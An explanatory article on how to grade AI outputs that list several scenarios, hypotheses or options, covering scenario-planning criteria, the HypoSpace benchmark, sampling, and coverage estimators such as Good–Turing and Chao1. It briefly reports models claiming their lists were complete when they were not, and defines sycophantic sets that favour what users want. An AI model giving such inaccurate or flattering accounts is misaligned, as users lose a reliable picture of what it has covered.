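# Evaluating AI outputs that set out a range of possibilities

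## What is a set of possibilities, and why is it hard to grade?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question with a possibility set, which is several scenarios, hypotheses or options instead of a single answer. They may produce one when people ask how a market might develop, what could explain an odd laboratory result, or which designs are worth trying.

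Researchers usually evaluate a language model by comparing its answers with an answer key, which works for arithmetic and most exam questions. A possibility set rarely comes with a key. When one does exist, the grader still has to judge the range of answers, because the user wanted a range and a set can be poor even if every answer in it is acceptable.

### Three kinds of set

A scenario set describes different ways the future could go. For example, a port authority that asks about 2040 might get one story in which trade keeps growing and another in which factories move closer to their customers and the docks empty. The term comes from scenario planning, the practice of preparing an organisation for several futures at once. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) merged 77 definitions from that field into one. It defines a scenario as a story about a possible and plausible future,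 driven by outside forces, that belongs to a set whose members differ in some meaningful way. That last part received the least attention in the literature, with words about sets and differences making up only about a fifth of the frequent vocabulary Spaniol and Rowland counted.

A hypothesis list offers candidate explanations for something already observed. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built around such lists. In one task, the model receives a top-down view of stacked blocks and has to propose three-dimensional arrangements that would produce that view. Blocks cannot float, so every occupied square holds a solid column, but the view doesn't show how tall each column is. With four occupied squares and columns of up to three blocks, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 arrangements fit the view equally well.

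An option space is the range of things someone could do or make, and the model's output is a selection from it. For example, a company might ask for ways to advertise a new drink and get a street stunt, a recipe contest and a series of short films. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) tests models on marketing requests like this one, collecting ten independent responses from each model to every prompt.

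### Why the answer key is missing

In the port example, the event has not happened yet. Only one outcome will eventually occur, and it will not settle whether the other scenarios were worth including. Even if trade grows until 2040, preparing for empty docks may have been sensible.

In the blocks example, many answers are right at once, and no later event will single one out. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the same observations fit several distinct explanations. The answer key would have to be a list, which a computer can write out in full for small artificial problems. Real data can also fit many explanations. When Chen and colleagues used real genetic observations, more than 100 of the hypotheses in their test still fitted.

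Nobody can list all the good ideas for the advertisements. An experienced marketer can recognise a good idea on sight, but nobody knows how many there are, so the marketer can't tell what share of them the model found.

These difficulties often occur together. For example, a question about the port in 2040 is about something that has not happened yet, and it has more reasonable answers than anyone could list.

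### What scenario planners ask of a set

Scenario planners had to judge sets of this kind decades before language models existed. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, a program that generates scenarios automatically, set out five criteria, with definitions that come mostly from a 1998 chapter by the planner Ian Wilson:

- Plausibility: the scenario could happen. This is weaker than being likely, and planners in this tradition do not rank the scenarios in a set by probability.
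- Internal consistency: the parts of the scenario do not contradict one another.
- Relevance: the scenario bears on the decision at hand. The same story can be relevant to a shipping line and useless to a hospital.
- Challenge: the scenario contests what the organisation already expects.
- Difference: the scenarios differ in structure, and are more than variations on one base case. Only this criterion applies to the set as a whole.

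The standard example is the scenario planning that the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell did in the early 1970s. Wack (1985), who ran the division responsible, described it in *Scenarios*. The planners began with four scenarios: growth without surprises, a tripling of the tax that oil-exporting governments took, a long period of low growth, and a shift towards coal and nuclear power. By Wack's account, each was internally consistent and together they covered a wide range of futures. But Shell's top managers could not use them, because they put numbers on uncertainties that everyone already knew about and offered no basis for a decision.

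In September 1972 the planners presented two groups of scenarios. The A scenarios assumed a disruption of the oil supply in 1975, when a price agreement with the exporting countries was due for renegotiation, and varied the response to it. The B scenarios assumed that the world would have enough oil, which was roughly what Shell's managers believed, and spelled out what this would take. One of them needed three miracles: explorers had to find very large reserves in every oil region at once, the exporting countries had to pump as much as their customers wanted, and there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because the system had no spare capacity.

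That scenario is hard to grade on its own because its value came from its effect on the rest of the set. It fails on plausibility, and Wack meant it to, because its improbability forced managers to see how much their comfortable view depended on.

Contradictions are easier to identify. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a simplified version of the Shell exercise with two drivers, which are the uncertain factors that separate one future from another. One is whether the exporters' cartel acts together, and the other is whether the region goes to war. A story in which the cartel imposes an embargo and then splits, while the embargo stays in force, is internally inconsistent because in their model a divided cartel cannot enforce an embargo.

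The disruption came in the autumn of 1973, about two years earlier than in the A scenarios. The Shell case is weak evidence that a set which meets the five criteria benefits its users. Wack himself reported that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives, treats the claim that Shell foresaw the price rise as hyperbole from later management writing. It also argues that Shell used scenarios to persuade managers, governments and the public that big oil companies had a lasting role. Scenarios can succeed at that without giving an accurate picture of what could happen.

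The criteria also leave a lot to the judgment of the person applying them. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) found little research on how to establish a scenario's quality. They proposed a rating method for crisis management and tested it for agreement between raters.

### Five good copies

Suppose a model returns one good idea in five wordings. Each version is plausible, consistent and relevant, and a grader who scores them separately gives each 9 out of 10. Another model returns five distinct ideas, which score 8 each. The first model gets the higher average, although it gives the reader only one idea.

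Real models behave like this. *GuidedSampling* (2025) reports a test using 100 model-generated solutions to each question. A second model extracted the core concept or theorem behind each solution. For 64% of the questions, the 100 solutions used fewer than three concepts in total. For about 36% of the questions, they all used the same one.

Raising the standard for individual answers does not fix the problem, because diversity is a property of the whole set. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, distinguishes novelty, which is how far one idea is from what people already know, from diversity, which is how broad the whole collection is. Five copies of the same new hypothesis are all novel, but they don't make a diverse set. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) makes a similar point about quality, which can improve in each answer while the answers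 stay just as alike.

To grade the set as a whole, a grader needs one rule for what counts as a valid answer and another for when two valid answers count as the same. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) builds both rules into each of its five tasks. Counting distinct valid answers can favour a different model from the one that gives the best single answers.

### How a language model produces a set

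A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. Each step depends on the tokens already chosen, so drawing "reopened" instead of "closed" early on can change the rest of the reply.

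Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. The software raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, they become roughly 67% and 33% at a temperature of 2, and 94% and 6% at 0.5. Near zero, the most likely token is drawn every time.

Raising the temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more varied, but not necessarily the possibilities it sets out, because two quite different strings of tokens can express the same idea. Some leading products also don't let users change the temperature. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, could not change it for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT 5.5 in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

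The probabilities come from training. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of it, and post-training then makes it follow instructions and suit human preferences. Geng and colleagues note that post-training often concentrates the probabilities as a side effect, which contributes to mode collapse, where a model mostly gives a few typical answers when many would be valid. A set can also be sycophantic, meaning that it favours what the user already believes or wants more than the evidence supports.

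The possibilities a model gives also depend on how they are requested. Someone who wants five can send the same request five times or ask once for a list of five. Separate requests are independent draws, so common answers can keep recurring. If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in k requests is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An answer with a 1% probability has about a 5% chance of appearing in five requests and a 63% chance in a hundred. In a list, the model can avoid earlier items because they are part of the text it is continuing.

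In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) compared separate requests and lists with a third approach, in which the user shows the model its earlier answers and asks for one more. On a set of school maths problems, separate requests gave the least varied wording for every model they tried. For one model, Qwen3-14B, 38% of the word sequences in a set were distinct with separate requests, against 70% with a list. The lists were shorter (3.6 solutions on average against 4.9), which tends to raise scores on this kind of measure. But the third approach also reached 70%, with nearly five solutions per set, so length doesn't fully explain the difference. With that approach, however, the same model's average accuracy fell from 94% to 73%. These results come from one maths dataset, and results for scenarios may differ.

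The two ways of asking give a grader different information. A hundred separate replies show how the model spreads its probability across answers. A list shows which answers the model can produce when asked to vary them, but because each item appears only once, the list alone doesn't show which ones the model would usually give.

### Comparing texts by machine

Deciding whether two scenarios are the same possibility takes judgement, and a person cannot read thousands of pairs. Researchers lean on two tools.

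A text embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Each list represents an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the angle between two arrows measures how far apart the texts are. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies this to groups of five research ideas by averaging the distance over all pairs in each group.

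A model judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs, usually with written instructions on what to look for. In *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), three judges compare a model's research idea with an expert's. Each judge votes twice on each of four qualities (effectiveness, novelty, detail and feasibility), for a total of six votes per quality. Human raters can check such judges. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, three doctoral students rated 20 ideas using the same instructions as the judge. This kind of voting still considers each idea separately, so five copies of a winning idea would all win.

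### The canal case

The following invented case is small enough that the measures can be calculated by hand. A shipping canal closes, and a freight company asks a language model what the situation could be six months later. The company cares whether the canal will be reopened (R), partly open (P) or closed (C), and whether insurers will keep (K) or withdraw (W) their cover for ships that use it.

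That gives six combinations. One, R with W, cannot occur because the canal authority will restore full traffic only while insurers cover the ships. The other five form the admissible set, which contains every possibility that fits the known facts, whether or not the model lists it.

| After six months | Insurers keep cover (K) | Insurers withdraw cover (W) |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened (R) | RK | impossible |
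| Partly open (P) | PK | PW |
| Closed (C) | CK | CW |

The model replies with five scenarios:

1. The canal is fully open again and insurers still cover the ships that use it (RK).
2. Traffic is back to normal, and shipowners can buy the same insurance as before (RK in other words).
3. Smaller ships get through in convoys, with their cover in place (PK).
4. The canal is still shut and insurers have pulled out (CW).
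5. The canal is fully open again, but insurers have pulled out (RW).

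## How is coverage measured when every valid possibility can be listed?

Calculating coverage requires knowing the full set of valid possibilities. Chen and colleagues built HypoSpace from puzzles small enough for a computer to list that full set, then tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on them.

### The puzzles and their answer lists

Besides the stacked blocks, one of HypoSpace's three tasks is about cause and effect. The model receives a few labelled nodes and the results of some experiments, each of which disturbed one node and recorded which nodes changed. It has to propose a causal graph, a diagram of arrows without loops, that would produce those results. A disturbance travels along the arrows. Suppose that disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes only C, and disturbing C changes nothing. The chain A → B → C explains this, and so does the same chain with an extra arrow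 from A to C.

The third task tells the model whether each of two parents has a trait and whether their offspring has it. The model proposes a Boolean rule that predicts the offspring's trait by combining the two inputs with operators such as AND, OR and NOT. One example is "the mother has it and the father does not". A rule is valid if it predicts the correct result for every observed pair of parents. The task limits how deeply the operators can nest, because otherwise the list of rules would be infinite.

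Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) explain in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* how they listed the valid possibilities for their own HypoSpace runs. For the causal task, a program generates every loop-free graph on four nodes, works out what each experiment would show, and groups the graphs that give identical results. Each group is the admissible set for those results. For the blocks task, the program tries every height for every column, and for the genetic task it builds every rule up to the depth limit. This only works for small puzzles, since there are 543 loop-free graphs on four labelled nodes and about 3.8 million on six.

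The program also needs a way to identify duplicates. Two causal graphs are the same if they have the same arrows, and two block structures are the same if every cell matches. Boolean rules are harder to compare. HypoSpace merges rules that differ only in the order, grouping or repetition of their terms, so "x AND y" equals "y AND x" and "x OR x" equals "x". It doesn't merge "NOT (x AND y)" with "(NOT x) OR (NOT y)", although these two always give the same answer.

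That choice has a large effect on the scores. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations. If one observation fixes the output for one combination, the other three are open, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of behaviour. One HypoSpace puzzle with a single observation has 40 admissible rules, so many of them must make identical predictions, and no further observation of parents and offspring could tell those apart. Chen and colleagues count these rules separately because they treat them as different mechanisms, but eight rules would be enough for someone who cared only about predictions.

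### The three scores

If a model makes N proposals, HypoSpace calculates:

- validity = number of valid proposals ÷ N
- uniqueness = number of proposals that repeat no earlier one ÷ N
- coverage = number of different valid proposals ÷ size of the admissible set

In the canal case the model made five proposals: RK, RK reworded, PK, CW and RW. Only RW is impossible, so validity is 4/5. Uniqueness is also 4/5, because only the second proposal repeats an earlier one. RW still counts as unique because uniqueness is scored regardless of validity. Coverage is 3/5, because the model proposed RK, PK and CW out of the five admissible combinations. It missed PW, where ships get through without cover, and CK, where the canal is shut but insurers haven't left.

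A coverage score means little without N. If the freight company had asked for two scenarios, the best possible coverage would have been 2/5. Chen and colleagues usually set N equal to the size of the admissible set. A perfect score is then possible, but every repeat or invalid proposal leaves one possibility uncovered.

### What the models found

On the hardest of the original causal puzzles, with six nodes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 each covered more than 99% of the admissible graphs. Claude Opus 4 covered 51%, mainly because only 59% of its graphs were valid, though it seldom repeated itself (90% uniqueness). GPT-4o covered 7%, mainly because it often repeated itself (23% uniqueness), although 73% of its graphs were valid.

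Because the three leading models were close to the maximum, Chen and colleagues tested them on larger sets. With 160 admissible causal graphs, validity stayed at 100% for all three, but coverage was 71% for GPT-5, 72% for Gemini and 58% for Grok-4. GPT-5's 160 correct answers contained about 114 different graphs and 46 repeats, but a grader who checked only correctness would have given it full marks. With 125 admissible block structures, validity was again 100%, and coverage was 75% for GPT-5, 65% for Gemini and 79% for Grok-4.

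The hardest Boolean puzzles gave every model trouble, even though their admissible sets were smaller:

| Model | Validity | Uniqueness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 21% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 14% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 50% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 49% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 37% | 36% |
| Grok-4 | 41% | 38% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37% | 24% | 24% |

GPT-4o and Llama, the only two models that answer without reasoning first, score highest on validity and lowest on coverage because they repeat a few safe rules. The stronger models also lost coverage through repeats, but they lost it too by proposing rules that contradicted the observations or broke the puzzle's limits. Low coverage alone therefore doesn't show that a model is repeating a few answers, and the other two scores are needed to explain it.

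All seven models tended to give simple rules. Chen and colleagues found that none recovered any admissible rule with four or five operators. The models also stopped too early when they could choose when to stop. On the puzzle with 40 admissible rules, GPT-4o gave nine and wrote that it had covered all the possibilities. Gemini stopped at 23 and Grok-4 at 22, and both wrote that this was enough. A model's statement that its list is complete is therefore poor evidence of completeness.

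Chen and colleagues also tested the models on one case with real data, taken from a 2016 map of gene interactions in yeast. The case includes six genes involved in transport inside the cell, and the observations record whether yeast survived losing each gene alone and each of seven pairs. GPT-5 and Grok-4 covered every admissible hypothesis, and Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 covered 86%. Claude Opus 4, Llama and GPT-4o produced no valid hypotheses, although most of their proposals differed from one another. Every score in this test is a multiple of one seventh, so the models were apparently scored on a list of about seven hypotheses rather than the more than 100 that Chen and colleagues mention for real observations. One small case provides little evidence about how coverage falls as real problems grow.

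### How much coverage should separate requests give?

Suppose a user sends the same request N times, and each reply gives one possibility. The chance that a possibility with probability p turns up at least once is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. Adding up these chances for all the admissible possibilities gives the expected number found:

expected number found = Σ [1 − (1 − pₕ)^N]

Here pₕ is the probability of possibility h, and Σ means the sum over the admissible set. Dividing this sum by the size of the set gives the expected coverage.

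For example, suppose a model answers the canal question with RK 60% of the time, PK 20%, CW 10%, and CK and PW 5% each. In five separate replies, the chances of seeing each answer at least once are about 99%, 67%, 41%, 23% and 23%. These add up to an average of about 2.5 of the five answers, so the expected coverage is about 50%. If all five answers were equally likely, the expected coverage would be about 67%.

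Chen and colleagues use the same reasoning to derive an upper limit. Suppose K possibilities hold a share α of the probability between them. The model can find at most K possibilities in that group. Of the N replies, N(1 − α) fall outside the group on average, and each of those can add at most one new possibility. The expected number found is therefore no more than

K + N(1 − α).

If 5 of 100 hypotheses hold 98% of the probability, 100 replies will include at most 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7 different hypotheses on average. If the other 95 share the remaining 2% equally, a user would need 4,750 replies on average to see any particular one of them.

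Chen and colleagues conclude from this that low coverage is inevitable when a model strongly prefers a few hypotheses and the number of replies is realistic. The mathematics is right, but it assumes that the replies are independent, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they are. It describes the general method as drawing replies independently from a fixed prompt, but its definitions of the three tasks include the model's earlier proposals in the model's input.

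For the main results, the models must have seen their earlier proposals, because independent draws couldn't plausibly produce such high scores. Independent draws cover the most on average when every possibility is equally likely, and even then 160 draws from a set of 160 would find only about 63% of it. GPT-5 and Gemini found 71% and 72%, and all three leading models found over 99% on the smaller graphs.

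The upper limit therefore doesn't explain the repeats in the main results. GPT-5 repeated graphs that were already in its context, which is a different failure from giving the same answer to separate requests. The limit does apply when someone asks a chatbot the same question in a new conversation each time, and it applies to the runs by Sinha and colleagues, who drew their samples in parallel. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for valid answers, and it covered 16% of the admissible causal graphs, 32% of the block structures and 10% of the Boolean rules. When they gave rare answers a larger reward, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%.

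### Temperature, larger budgets and forced complexity

Chen and colleagues tried some simple ways to raise coverage on the hard Boolean puzzles. Changing the temperature made no consistent difference. At temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, Gemini covered 46%, 50% and 50%, while Claude Opus 4 covered 23%, 17% and 25%. These differences are within the variation they report for each setting. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from sampling, did no better.

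They also allowed three times as many proposals. Claude's coverage rose by about 2 percentage points, GPT-4o's fell by 1 and Gemini's fell by 10. Adding proposals to a list can't remove any possibilities from it, so the falls must reflect differences between runs. The results suggest that allowing more proposals doesn't raise coverage dramatically, but they are too noisy to rule out a modest gain.

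The last method, complexity-stratified prompting, targeted the preference for simple rules. Chen and colleagues asked for rules with exactly one operator, then exactly two, and so on. They compared this with a baseline in which the model could see its earlier proposals and had to avoid repeating them. Four of the seven models improved: GPT-4o from 5% to 14%, Claude from 18% to 26%, Grok-4 from 33% to 37% and Llama from 1% to 5%. The other three got worse: GPT-5 fell from 38% to 31%, Gemini from 37% to 28% and DeepSeek-R1 from 26% to 6%.

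The gains on complex rules were small. The reported percentages fit a total of 78 admissible rules, 29 of them complex. If those totals are right, Grok-4 found five complex rules where it had found none before, and GPT-5, Claude and Llama found one each, though GPT-5 also found seven fewer simple rules. Chen and colleagues also divided the proposals among the levels according to how many admissible rules each level contained, which a real user wouldn't know.

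### Do newer models still concentrate on a few answers?

The newer HypoSpace runs use small open models. *MS-TTRL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method that treats a model's own most frequent answer as the correct one. On the blocks, this brought accuracy close to 100% in several settings, while the models settled on one dominant answer. Two sizes of the Qwen3 model both ended with 9.07% coverage. Their scores would match exactly if each gave only one valid answer per puzzle.

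Coverage scores also depend heavily on how they are averaged. After the same training, Qwen3-8B's coverage of the causal graphs was 37% when Zhang and colleagues averaged over puzzles, but 17% when they pooled all the admissible graphs. Suppose one puzzle has a single solution and another has nine, and a model finds one in each. The average over puzzles is (100% + 11%) ÷ 2 = 56%, but the pooled coverage is only 20%, because the model has found 2 of the 10 solutions.

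For more recent leading models, the closest evidence comes from other puzzles. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 puzzles, including sudokus and mazes, with three to eight solutions each, and asked each model every puzzle 100 times. The score, normalised entropy, is 0 if a model always gives the same solution and 1 if it gives all of them equally often. GPT scored 0.29, Gemini 0.45 and Claude 0.48, compared with 0.82 for human participants. On the sudokus, GPT scored 0.02. However, the human score measures variety across a group of people, and one person asked the same puzzle 100 times might also keep giving the same answer.

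Coverage can be high even when entropy is low. If a puzzle has four solutions and, over 100 requests, a model gives one of them 97 times and the others once each, its coverage is 100% but its normalised entropy is only about 0.12. A user who asks once or twice will almost certainly see the solution the model gives most often.

A model may be able to find a solution that it rarely gives. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested this on six open models by adding facts to a puzzle until only one solution remained. On symbolic puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave the least common ones in 4–10% of ordinary requests, but in at least 95% of requests on average once the added facts ruled out the others. The same test would work for the canal. If the company adds that insurers have withdrawn and that the canal isn't closed, only PW is left, because RW is impossible.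 If the model then describes PW, it was already able to find it. But the added facts make the problem easier, so success doesn't show that the model considered PW when it wrote its first list.

### From puzzles to real questions

Chen and colleagues say that HypoSpace does not measure real scientific discovery. One good reason to believe them is that, even within HypoSpace, a model's coverage on one task is a poor guide to its coverage on another. For example, Grok-4 had the lowest coverage of the three leading models on the 160 causal graphs and the highest on the 125 block structures.

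Hou and Tang also tested more realistic problems, adapting tasks in scheduling meetings, planning trips and colouring graphs so that each had two to six valid answers. Every model that could do a task still gave one answer far more often than an even draw would. Shuffling the order of the facts in the prompt, which had helped on their puzzles, did not make the answers to the meeting-scheduling tasks more varied. The tendency to favour one answer seems to carry over from one kind of problem to another, but which answer is favoured and which remedy works depend on the problem. They did not test open-ended questions.

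HypoSpace also gives every admissible hypothesis the same weight, although in real questions some matter more than others. For the freight company, overlooking CW might be ruinous and overlooking PK merely annoying, yet either omission would lower coverage by 20 percentage points. And a list is complete only within the terms someone has chosen, so a model could score 100% and still miss the true explanation. The canal table, for example, has no row for a rival route that takes most of the traffic, and a Boolean rule about two parents can't include the effect of diet.

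A low score is probably more informative than a high one. If a model repeats itself when the rules are explicit and the list is short, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a larger task with vaguer rules. A high score shows only that the model can cover a small, well-defined set of possibilities.

Researchers are now building tests that are closer to practice. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests whether AI agents can recover several hypotheses by exploring data, and accepts an estimated effect if its size is within 10% of the right value. *Before the Action* (2026) does not rely on a complete list. Each case has a reference set of hypotheses, but a well-supported hypothesis can be valid even if it is not in that set. The reference set is therefore compared with the models' sets as another anonymous entry.

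## How can coverage be estimated when nobody knows the full list?

When a computer can list every possibility, as with causal graphs on four nodes, evaluators can check coverage directly. For a question such as how a port might change by 2040, nobody can write a full list. Evaluators instead measure coverage against a reference list from experts or past cases, a pool of everything that several people and models proposed, or a statistical estimate based on how often the answers repeat.

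### Reference lists

*Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) compares the research ideas that models propose with a reference list of the future work ideas in published papers. In a comparison like this, a good idea that the papers' authors didn't think of counts as a miss. Human raters in the same study did find some of the models' ideas both relevant and novel.

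A short list can also overstate a model's coverage. Suppose the freight company's staff remember earlier canal closures and write down RK, PK and CW. The model named all three, so its coverage of the staff's list is 3/3, although its true coverage is 3/5. If the model then added PW, a grader using this list would mark PW wrong, even though it is admissible.

Exact matches are rare when ideas are written as free text, so Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured distances between ideas instead. Their reference list was 200 product ideas from students. For each one, they found the nearest idea in a pool from GPT-4o, defining distance as one minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas in the pool to 0.478 with 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance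 fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind of product idea, generally treated two ideas as identical if the distance between them was 0.2 or less. In one of its examples, a wristband that charges a phone is 0.45 away from a belt for carrying keys and pens. The typical student idea was even farther, at 0.478, from the closest of the 1,000 AI ideas, so it had no real counterpart among them. The measure also doesn't count AI ideas that resemble nothing on the students' list.

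### Pools

An evaluator can pool proposals from several people and models, remove invalid ones and duplicates, and calculate what share of the remainder each contributor named. The pool can include good ideas that no expert wrote down in advance.

Suppose the pool for the canal contains RK, PK, CW and CK. The model named three of the four, so it scores 75%. Its true coverage is 60%, because the full list also includes PW, which nobody thought of. A score against a pool can overstate coverage but never understate it, as long as every entry is admissible and the pool includes the model's own proposals. If a new contributor adds PW, the model's score drops to 60% although its answer hasn't changed. Scores from different pools are therefore hard to compare.

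Contributors who think alike leave the same gaps. Different models often give similar answers, but mixing them still helps. Terwiesch and colleagues found that 100 ideas drawn equally from four companies' models were about as varied as the students' ideas, while ideas from any single model were less varied. But a varied pool can still lack something important.

### Estimating what is missing from repeats

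Contributors have probably named most of what they are going to name once almost every new proposal repeats an old one, but there are probably many more to come while almost every proposal is still new.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they haven't caught yet. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams did this for animals in 1943, and how Efron and Thisted later applied the idea to Shakespeare, treating each word as a species. They used the words that appear only rarely in the plays and poems to estimate that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them.

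Suppose a model answers the same open question 200 times, with one idea per reply. After merging the repeats, the evaluator has 60 distinct ideas. Of these, 20 appeared once (written f₁ = 20), 10 appeared twice (f₂ = 10) and the other 30 appeared more often.

The Good–Turing estimator gives the chance that the next reply will contain a new idea. I. J. Good published it in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to Good's codebreaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. To see how it works, set one of the 200 replies aside and check whether its idea appears in the other 199. For 20 of the replies it doesn't, because those ideas appeared only once. So about 20/200 = 10% of replies are new relative to the rest, and the estimate for the next reply is the same:

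chance that the next reply is new ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of replies. The 60 ideas account for about 90% of the model's probability. Statisticians call this share the sample coverage, which is different from coverage as defined earlier. The remaining 10% could be spread across five unseen ideas or five hundred.

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many unseen ideas there are. Suppose that the rare ideas all have the same chance of appearing, and that each turns up λ times on average in 200 replies. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, the chances that such an idea appears zero times, once or twice are:

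- zero times: e^(−λ)
- once: λ × e^(−λ)
- twice: (λ² ÷ 2) × e^(−λ)

If f₀ is the number of unseen ideas, then f₁ should be about λ × f₀ and f₂ about (λ² ÷ 2) × f₀. Dividing f₁² by 2f₂ cancels λ and leaves f₀:

unseen ideas ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

In the example, this is 20² ÷ (2 × 10) = 20, so the estimated total is 60 + 20 = 80 and the estimated coverage is 60/80 = 75%.

Some ideas are usually rarer than others, which makes the expected number of unseen ideas higher than the formula's estimate. Chao1 is therefore better read as a minimum, and 75% is probably too high a figure for coverage. The estimate is also sensitive to small counts. If only 5 ideas had appeared twice, it would have been 60 + 40 = 100.

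Mistakes in sorting the replies affect both estimators. If the evaluator fails to merge two wordings of one idea, each may count as an idea seen once, and the estimate rises. Rare errors have the same effect, so the evaluator has to remove invalid answers such as RW before counting.

### How many product ideas are there?

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, used repeated ideas to estimate how many different ideas a group could produce. They collected five sets of ideas, 1,368 in total, from students on product development and innovation courses. Most students contributed five. Other students then grouped the ideas that were identical or essentially identical. In the strict count, two ideas were the same if at least 70% of the raters who saw both said so.

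Their main model assumes that there are T possible ideas, all equally likely. The expected number of distinct ideas among n is then

u = T × (1 − e^(−n/T))

and an evaluator who knows u and n can solve for T. The students' 249 ideas for web-based products included 238 distinct ones, which gives a T of 2,735. Their 311 ideas for classroom technology included 271, which gives 1,103. The 95% intervals are wide, at 1,493 to 4,762 for the web products and 806 to 1,493 for the classroom. Kornish and Ulrich also tried replacing the equal chances with the frequencies they had observed, which raised the estimates by 4–10%.

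The definition of "the same idea" matters more. For one set of 290 products for college students, the strict rule leaves 271 distinct ideas and an estimated total of 2,115. If half the raters are enough to make two ideas identical, 252 remain, and the same equation gives a total of only about 1,000. Kornish and Ulrich also grouped this set into broader clusters, and estimated the totals using the observed frequencies:

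| What counts as one possibility | Found | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct idea | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| A shared need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| A general category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

The same 290 ideas cover most of the categories but few of the possible individual ideas. A coverage estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states how finely they divided the possibilities. If the division is fine enough, new ones may keep appearing indefinitely. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the Good–Turing ratio to items written by models, grouping them by how many words they shared. With a fine grouping, nearly every item counted as new, and the estimated chance that the next would be new stayed close to 100%.

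Meincke and colleagues applied Kornish and Ulrich's method to GPT-4, asking it for ideas for physical products that college students could buy for less than about $50. They generated around 1,200 ideas in one session and repeated this five times. With a basic prompt, 13.8% of the ideas were repeats, and the estimated total number of distinct ideas was about 3,700. Prompting the model to list short titles, make them bolder and more different, and then write the descriptions raised the estimate to about 4,700.

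Kornish and Ulrich's students had a similar brief, and the estimates for their two sets were 2,115 and 2,056. These estimates don't show that GPT-4 could reach more ideas than the students, because human raters identified the students' repeats, while Meincke and colleagues used an embedding threshold to identify GPT-4's. GPT-4 could also see its earlier ideas, which discourages repeats, but the equation assumes independent draws.

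GPT-4's ideas also weren't equally likely. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from all the prompts in the study, a collapsible laundry hamper appeared 30 times. If there were 3,700 equally likely ideas, each would appear about once in every three samples of that size. Assuming that ideas are equally likely when they aren't makes the estimated total too low. In the example with 60 distinct ideas in 200 replies, the equal-chances equation gives a total of about 63, while Chao1 gives 80.

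Repeats were far more common in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* by Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics in language processing. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Si and colleagues then discarded any idea whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with an earlier one. About 200 of the 4,000 (5%) remained, and the number of new ideas had levelled off.

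Meincke and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.8, but with a different embedding model, so the two duplicate rates aren't directly comparable. The topics in Si and colleagues' study were also narrower, and every idea followed a template. The levelling off still shows that this model, with this prompt, would produce few new ideas, though not that each topic contains only 200 research ideas.

### What a model can reach and what is possible

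Kornish and Ulrich define the total as the number of ideas that an unlimited number of comparable people would produce. They point out that schoolchildren, engineers and surgeons would give different results if asked for ideas for surgical instruments. The estimate therefore depends on which people or AI system produced the ideas.

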